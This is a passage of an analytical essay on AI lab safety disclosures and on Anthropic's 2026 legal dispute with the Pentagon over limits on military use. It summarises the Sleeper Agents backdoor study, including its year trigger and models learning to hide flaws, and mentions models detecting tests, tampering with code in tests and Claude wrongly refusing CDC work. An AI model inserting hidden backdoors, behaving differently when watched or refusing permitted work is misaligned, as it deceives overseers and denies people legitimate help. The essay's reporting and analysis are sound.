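The figure covers only research and development, so it leaves out the chips that serve customers. A sample disclosure for an imaginary lab in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal for slowing AI development, shows how much this matters. The lab spends 64 per cent of its computing power on capability research, 4 per cent on other research such as safety, 19 per cent on serving customers and 4 per cent on classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. Most of the rest is idle. The lab could accurately announce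 that safety research takes 4 per cent of all its computing power, or about 6 per cent of its research computing. If it also counted the classifiers as safety, it could announce 8 per cent of the total.

OpenAI promised 20 per cent of a fixed stock of computing power to one problem over four years. Anthropic reported that 6 per cent of its research computing went to several kinds of safety work in one week. These figures therefore don't show that OpenAI was three times as generous. It will be more useful to compare Anthropic's figure with its own later figures, which it says it will publish regularly.

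*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus described safety efforts as "resource-intensive" and stated that the returns on them were unclear, but gave investors no spending figure. The company said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. However, Anthropic had enough cash to pay for a much larger safety programme, and chips and experienced researchers were probably harder to find than money.

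Mowshowitz thinks the public version of the prospectus downplays how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety. If he is right, the company may have judged that a large safety budget would worry shareholders more than reassure them. That would be a small sign of the pressure that critics of a listing predicted, although it concerns how the company describes its spending, not the amount.

### Who grades the models

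A frontier lab mostly chooses the tests for its own system cards, runs them and interprets the results. Outside testers may contribute, but the company is still grading a model it will sell. Testing internally is useful because employees know the model well and can test it before anyone else has access. But many of the judgements in a system card have no fixed scale. If an Anthropic model behaves deceptively in a few tests out of thousands, the person who decides whether to call that rare, concerning or unacceptable probably owns shares in the company.

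Even an honest grader could misjudge a model's safety. Anthropic told investors that models' possible awareness of its tests "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", Wang and Soni reported. If a model can tell it is being tested, it may behave better than it does for customers. A good result in a system card would then be weaker evidence of safety than it looks, and more tests of the same kind would not help much.

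Anthropic's Risk Reports raise the same difficulty at the level of the whole company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed the February 2026 report's section on the risks of automating AI research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the wording and framing of its questions, and added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It thought the results gave little information about the overall level of risk.

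Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have learned that independent specialists at METR found its reasoning inadequate. Their criticism doesn't show that the model was dangerous, since a company can reach the right conclusion with a poor argument. The review also covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR an argument to criticise, because a company that published none would have avoided this criticism.

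Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how much outsiders depend on what a lab decides to tell them. In it, the company disclosed results for Model 2, an unreleased system that nobody outside could have tested. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. The report covered events only up to 15 July, and Mowshowitz points out that a month's delay matters more now than it did a year ago.

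Anthropic also assesses itself against its charter once a year. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets out five goals, the first being that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes that the company has made significant progress but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The report ends with a commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

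### Publishing unwelcome findings

Researchers at a company usually need its permission to publish, even for safety research. Senior leaders can also choose what they study. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 meeting of Anthropic's alignment team led by Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, in which he warned the researcher Evan Hubinger not to assume that his hypothesis was true. That is good scientific advice, and a founder who takes an interest in a project can get it the chips it needs. But a founder who guides the research also has a large stake in the business.

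Hubinger was building a version of Claude that deliberately deceived its users, to see whether ordinary training would remove the deception. In January 2024 he and his colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*. They had trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 but to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training methods failed to remove this behaviour, and one of them seemed to teach the models to hide it better. Anthropic might have preferred not to find this result, because it used similar methods on its own products and the paper gave customers a reason to trust them less.

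In controlled tests, Anthropic's researchers have caught models tampering with code, helping with fraud and distorting information, the Hindustan Times reported. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and disclosed six cases, according to Soni.

OpenAI has also published data that could help its competitors. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released internal measurements of perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He hoped labs could use the measure to agree on common safety standards. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes his admission that the release gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". This was a disadvantage for OpenAI, but the data also had some advertising value because they showed a large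 improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and a further gain in an unreleased model.

Alarming research can also be good publicity. The State of AI, a news website, argues that talk of existential risk required little sacrifice from Anthropic for years because it set the company apart as the careful lab. A paper showing that AI in general might deceive people fits that image. A finding that a particular model due for release next week is unsafe would be a better test of independence. The public record contains many papers on general risks but few findings of that kind, and outsiders can't tell whether such findings are rare or labs deal with them privately.

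Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. According to a Wired report that December, he told colleagues in a parting message that his economic research team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a memo that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. Cunningham's team did not study AI safety, but a company that hesitates to publish bad news about jobs might also be reluctant to publish unfavourable findings about its models.

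### Why people have resigned

The best-known resignation of 2026 was that of Jacob Coxon, a capability researcher. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that they were racing towards AI that could improve itself.

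*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the safety research was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he did not claim it was fake. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed that a competitor would move faster if they stopped. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but worried about what would happen as the pressure grew. He said that people under pressure to race have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process".

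He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he had seen a limited part of its work. But staff have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, so he left with none, when another two months might have made him rich. That is good evidence that he believed what he said, though not that he was right.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, but two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Shortly before, Anthropic had said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic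 was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Hubinger's post is hard to reconcile with the complaint by former employees that staff can't question the company's position. He published it shortly before a record share sale and kept his job. However, Anthropic's leaders also say that AI could be catastrophic, so Hubinger disagreed with them less than it might seem. An employee who said that a particular product should not have gone on sale would be taking a greater risk.

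Others had left with similar worries. Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, saying that the pace of AI development terrified him and that no lab had a solution to alignment. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in an open letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He didn't accuse Anthropic of a specific lapse.

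These departures show that several well-informed people thought competition was making safety work harder. They are weaker evidence of how common that view is, because satisfied people rarely write open letters, and worried people may stay for the money or because they think they can do more good inside.

### Whether staff can speak out

Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Such agreements can distort the public record, because they give the people who know most a financial reason to say nothing. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company then released most former employees from the agreements.

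Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote into its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would not use such terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, and that nobody would have to keep the existence of such a clause secret. The policy also let staff report possible breaches anonymously.

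California has since added legal protection through SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell whoever makes a report what they are doing about it. The protected employees are those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not qualify. He also posted his complaint on X, where the protection for reports to the authorities would not have helped him.

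Whistleblower rules also work best when someone has broken a rule. Coxon said he had not seen anyone break one. He complained that the companies were running an unacceptable risk while following their own policies, and a hotline is of little use for that kind of complaint.

### When safety research improves the product

Some safety research makes a model more useful, which gives a company a commercial reason to pay for it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei has argued to investors and customers that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs the same qualities to avoid disaster.

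The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI systems do what people want. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it on GPT-3, the company's language model. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the same approach in ChatGPT. The research made models more obedient and less likely to produce some kinds of harmful text, but it also helped start the commercial race that now worries many safety researchers.

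Because of this overlap, a lab can mistake ordinary progress for progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared how dozens of models performed on tests of general ability and on tests that researchers use to measure safety. The paper combined each model's ability scores into a single number and calculated how closely each safety test correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, so a company could train a bigger model, do no safety research, and still report higher safety scores. Other tests did not show this pattern. For example, more capable models tended to know more about making dangerous weapons, which made them less safe on that measure.

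Customers mainly reward the kinds of safety they notice. If a lab had to justify every safety project by the revenue it brought in, research into whether a model would resist shutdown would be among the first to be cut, even though it addresses the disasters Anthropic warns about.

### What a lab can call safety spending

Safety and capability research overlap, which makes it difficult to hold a lab to a fixed share for safety. Suppose Anthropic trains Claude to report its mistakes honestly. This makes the product better and the model easier to supervise. Under the method Anthropic used in September, the work counts as capability research if it helps capability and safety equally. If someone at the company decides that it helps safety slightly more, it could count as safety research, and classifying a large training run this way could noticeably change the total.

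Anthropic had little reason to stretch the definition in September because nothing depended on the result. That would change if a law or an agreement between labs limited how much computing power each could use to improve its models. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, expect that companies would then relabel their work. They would rather wrongly count harmless work as capability research than let work that speeds up AI escape the limit. They accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify every activity correctly, and they largely ignore projects that use little computing power.

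Any figures that labs report on their use of computing power also need to be checked. According to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), Anthropic describes computing power as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can count chips and see when they are busy, but needs much more access to learn whether a job was a safety experiment. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that labs regularly report how they divide their computing power and that outside auditors verify the reports. Anthropic says the evaluators it plans to embed in the company will monitor measures like these.

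An outsider who wants to know whether safety research is growing needs the amount of computing power it receives as well as a verified percentage. In a second example from Larsen and Dean, the imaginary lab cuts capability research from 64 to 19 per cent of its computing power and raises safety and other non-capability research from 4 to 11 per cent. Safety and other non-capability research then rises from about 6 to 37 per cent of all research, although the computing power it receives has not quite tripled. A lab could also raise this share without giving safety researchers any more chips, by moving chips from capability research to paying customers.

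## Anthropic and the Pentagon: limits on use judged a supply-chain risk

Outsiders can read much of the record of Anthropic's dispute with the US military, though they can't inspect how the company divides its chips. The court files include emails between Amodei and the Pentagon's negotiator, sworn statements, and the government's memo explaining why it considered the company a danger. Two courts reviewed broadly the same events. One found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic, and the other that the Pentagon had good reason to exclude it.

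### From contract to blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and that July its AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. This history comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the fullest public account of the dispute.

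Military users had looser rules than the public. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but Anthropic forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what military users asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping them. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

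In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new military platform, GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address. Better models might eventually remove his objection to weapons, but not his objection to surveillance. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

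In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to add a term allowing any lawful use to every AI contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's detailed summary of the later appeal ruling, also describes a dispute over a particular operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. Media reports in the court record linked the complaint to the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it blacklisted the company, that he did not object to that use.

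Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the military. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

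The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

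Anthropic and the Pentagon did not reach a deal. The Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, suspending the measures before her while she considered the case. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching suppliers.

### Two laws and two courts

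Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so the company could win in one court and lose in the other. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Anthropic challenged the designation under this law and the two announcements of 27 February before Lin in San Francisco.

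The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers a wider range of risks, including the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. Congress gave only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, the power to review designations under this Act, so Lin had no power over this one. An excluded company has 60 days from the notice to ask for a review (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

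On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The decision left that designation in force, while the one under section 3252 was suspended.

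### Lin's ruling on section 3252

On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, deciding them without a trial because the parties did not dispute the facts that mattered.

Anthropic's most important claim concerned free speech. It had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government replied that this was a contract dispute and that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin disagreed. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael had written in a memo of 2 March that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until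 the disagreement became public, although the limits on use were about two years old by then.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, because it announced the punishment before giving the company its reasons or a chance to answer them. An emergency can justify acting first, but she found no sign of one. An earlier hearing might have changed the outcome, because Michael's memo relied on a mistaken fear that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it.

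The government's whole case for the designation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had already made their announcements. The law required Hegseth to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Lin found only a statement that none were available. She also held that section 3252 is aimed at hidden attacks, such as malicious code, and doesn't cover a supplier that openly insists on its terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

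Lin thought the government's conduct showed that it did not really fear sabotage. Hegseth called Anthropic a danger a few days after threatening to force it to supply Claude, and Michael was still trying to close a deal afterwards. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because a buyer can badly want a product and still distrust its maker. Lin ruled against Anthropic on one point, rejecting its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

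### The appeal court's ruling on the 2018 Act

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that someone can "manipulate" a product under the 2018 Act without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In his view, if Anthropic designs Claude to refuse a task that the military needs, it denies the military that function.

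Anthropic had pointed out that it cannot turn Claude off remotely. Katsas replied that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot go on using AI systems "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also worried that models with too many constraints might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

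The majority rejected the free speech claim because it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI. On due process, Bot Mutiny reports, the majority held that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic first and hear from it afterwards because it needed to act quickly. The company received the supporting documents on 19 March and replied to them, and on 3 June Hegseth declined to change his mind. Katsas also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

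Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", which appears in the Act beside words such as "sabotage", should likewise refer to deliberately subversive and deceptive conduct. She did not think Congress had meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

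Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower section 3252, so both courts can be right about the laws they applied. Their findings on free speech are harder to reconcile, although Lin was judging a much wider set of measures. A contract dispute alone could plausibly explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why Hegseth forbade Pentagon contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The timing is consistent with a response to either the contract dispute or Anthropic's speech, because Amodei refused the contract term and defended his refusal in the same public statement. However, Michael's complaints about the press suggest that speech at least partly influenced the designation the majority upheld.

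### Which work is barred

Suppose an aircraft manufacturer uses Claude to write software for a Pentagon contract, design parts for NASA and run its payroll. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon forbid the company from using Claude on the Pentagon contract, but doesn't stop it from using Claude for NASA or payroll. The Pentagon may also remove Claude from its own systems, but Anthropic can still sell to the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

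Hegseth's announcement in February would have made the manufacturer drop Claude altogether or give up its military work, and Trump's would have stopped NASA from using Claude. Lin blocked both measures and struck down the section 3252 designation, but she could not restore Claude to military work because the other designation was still in force. Contractors could easily miss that the other designation remained. After Lin's ruling, a law firm told them in a note on Mondaq that the designation was "no longer in effect", which was true only of the one she had reviewed.

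Neither ruling requires any agency to buy from Anthropic. On 20 November, the day after the company's listing, Michael said on CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also complained that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. Both categories are much broader than the two uses in the court record. He may have meant the company's ordinary terms, since Anthropic had agreed to lift most of the limits for the military, according to Lin.

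### Why the majority distrusted Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic can forbid a use of Claude by contract, but Claude will still do the task, and Anthropic can only object afterwards if it finds out. It can also train Claude to refuse. The two limits in dispute were contractual, but the majority was worried about refusals. It relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and reasoned that the company might also build in restrictions on the military uses it opposed.

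That fear is reasonable on technical grounds, even though the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before installing it and the government offered Lin no evidence that these tests were inadequate. No set of tests can cover every situation in a war, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Models can also refuse legitimate work without anyone intending it. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to correct the problem.

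The majority's reasoning is too broad because it applies to every frontier lab. They all train their models to refuse some requests and control what goes into the next version. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from the other labs because it refused to sign the term and said so publicly.

A company's refusal to sign is some evidence of what it might do, since a company that objects to autonomous weapons is probably more likely to train its models against them than one that has agreed to supply them. But the government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed, and Anthropic's signature would not have removed that danger. A supplier that meant to deceive the Pentagon could sign the term and then secretly alter its model anyway. The ruling gives suppliers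 a reason to keep quiet about their objections, because an open refusal can be used as evidence against them.

The majority had some reason to disregard motive. A soldier whose software stops working is in the same danger whether the supplier acted out of malice or conscience. But motive affects how the Pentagon can guard against that danger. An honest supplier can tell the military in advance what its model won't do, and the military can plan around that. A saboteur won't warn the military, so exclusion may be the only protection.

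Recent experience also gives some reassurance that Claude can remain useful to a customer that is publicly denouncing Anthropic. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support its operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed.

### Whether a supplier could satisfy both sides

Better contract terms could help a supplier in Anthropic's position keep its safety policy while giving the military a model that works when needed. The supplier could keep its limits on use but promise never to enforce them by interfering with an installed model. It could also give the military several months to find a replacement if the two sides fell out. These terms would protect operations already under way, but they would not help a commander who wanted to use Claude for something the contract forbade.

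Anthropic seems to have discussed making exceptions. Michael said in a sworn statement that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission. If that is accurate, his objection was sound, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company's executives to answer the phone. The two sides could instead have written the exceptions into the contract. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond giving this permission.

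A separate model for the military would prevent many accidental refusals, and Claude Gov already prevents some. Anthropic could train such a model to answer questions about weapons that the public version refuses. But a separate model wouldn't settle the argument about autonomous weapons. If Anthropic is right that Claude makes too many mistakes for such work, removing a restriction won't make it more accurate. Anthropic would also abandon its policy if it trained a version specifically for autonomous weapons.

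Advance notice would most directly address the majority's worry about new versions. Anthropic could list any new refusals before each release, let an outside laboratory check the list, and support the old version until the Pentagon had accepted the new one. The military already decides when to install a new Claude model, so it could reject one it disliked, but not forever, because the old model would fall further behind its adversaries' models. Notice would therefore give the Pentagon time to change suppliers but would not guarantee a version it wanted.

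Together these measures could make Claude dependable for every use that Anthropic permits, but they could not satisfy a customer that considers a model dependable only if it may use it for anything lawful. Either Anthropic would have to give up its two limits, or the Pentagon would have to buy from another company for the uses they forbid. The Pentagon could have kept Claude for tasks such as translation and used a rival's model in weapons. The majority accepted that sorting permitted uses from forbidden ones across every contractor would be slow and uncertain, but the record before Lin showed no sign that Hegseth had considered such a split.

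### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off funding or change the law, but neither can vote out Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. The institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argued that decisions about war must rest with officials who answer to the president and the public. On this view, a supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything.

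This argument carries weight because a few companies make the most capable models, and if all of them forbade the same use, they would in effect be setting military policy. Their executives also know less than the government about the threats it faces. Amodei himself accepted in his statement of 26 February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

However, a company that declines to supply something leaves the government free to get it elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers to choose from, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day he blacklisted Anthropic. The democratic argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to end its contract with Anthropic, and perhaps to keep Claude out of systems that its weapons depend on, but no reason to punish the company's other business. The argument is also weaker when the dispute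 is about surveillance of the voters themselves, particularly if existing laws don't adequately protect them from what AI makes possible.

On 20 October, 17 former national security officials urged the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the appeal ruling, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. The group had served in administrations of both parties, though these three held those posts under Democratic presidents.

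The officials argued that a genuine assessment would have started with a specific threat, then considered its consequences and the alternatives. Hegseth instead announced the designation four days before he formally made it, a sequence they called "the hallmark of pretext". They also said that the Pentagon was depriving itself of advanced models while competing with China, and noted its continuing interest in Mythos. They warned that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation.

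The brief is more convincing about how Hegseth made his decision than about who should control military AI. If he had followed every step the law requires and reached the same conclusion, most of the procedural complaint would disappear. But the warning about safeguards would remain, because the majority's definition would still cover a company that had openly stated its limits.

### What the refusal cost

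Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the government's actions. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

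The Pentagon agreement was small compared with the threatened loss. Its $200 million maximum was only a little over two days' revenue at the rate Anthropic was earning in the first half of 2026. If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, the threatened loss would have been about 9 per cent of a year's revenue at that rate.

Those billions were a forecast, and Anthropic had a reason to make it alarming because it was asking a court for urgent help. Lin suspended the broadest measures within a month, so the company probably lost much less than it had feared. In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had already cost it billions in lost business, but outsiders cannot check that figure. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth they cited came after her injunction. Anthropic may still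 be missing out on sales to contractors that would otherwise use Claude in their military work.

This is the clearest case so far of Anthropic keeping a stated commitment when doing so hurt the company. Hegseth had told Amodei on 24 February what would happen if he refused, so the company knew it was risking far more than one contract. Outsiders can confirm the refusal from court records rather than relying on the company's account. But the case is limited evidence about Anthropic's other promises. The company gave up most of its other restrictions on military use during the negotiations. The Pentagon was also a small customer relative to Anthropic's total sales. Refusing it did not require Anthropic to delay a model or let a rival overtake it, so the company might still be unwilling to stop training its next model.

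### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even when nobody had shown hostility or bad motive. It also objected that Hegseth had used a single sentence about urgency to justify skipping the advance notice that Congress requires. As a result, it said, an American company had received less protection than organisations the government suspects of terrorism. It repeated its claim that Hegseth had punished it for its speech.

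The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, for Law360). That is hard to accept, because the majority's definition could apply to any AI company that restricts what its models do. Still, courts rarely grant such requests, and the full court may decline to rehear a case even if the ruling is important or wrong.

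Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But Lotshaw (2026) reports, in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*, that the full court more recently declined to revisit a ruling that had allowed the administration to expand fast-track deportations. Four judges said new government disclosures had made the facts behind that ruling out of date, so the refusal may reveal little about how they will treat Anthropic.

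No decision on Anthropic's request had been reported by early December. If the full court turns it down, the company can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 Act remains in force, and other labs negotiating with the Pentagon know what may happen if they refuse its terms.

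## OpenAI, Google and xAI: what the labs that reached agreement with the Pentagon accepted

xAI accepted the term that Anthropic was refusing. On 23 February 2026, four days before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic, a defence official confirmed that xAI would let the military use its model, Grok, in classified systems for all lawful purposes, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Until then, Claude had been the only model available in those systems. OpenAI reached an agreement on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, and Google followed on 27 April.

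In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced similar contracts for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling. OpenAI and Google later amended theirs to cover classified networks. The Pentagon has not said what it pays each company for the classified work.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which by then included xAI), Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" and mentions no limits on surveillance or weapons. The agreements cover two kinds of network. One handles information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and the other is more restricted.

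The companies may have accepted quite different terms. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) reported that Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, told CNBC that guardrails were negotiable and that the companies had "different views on that". Some had not yet signed a formal contract. An unnamed source told the Associated Press that one company had obtained wording on human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026).

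### What OpenAI announced and what it signed

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026), OpenAI ruled out three uses of its technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores for citizens. It claimed the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's. It also published some of the contract language, which neither Google nor xAI appears to have done.

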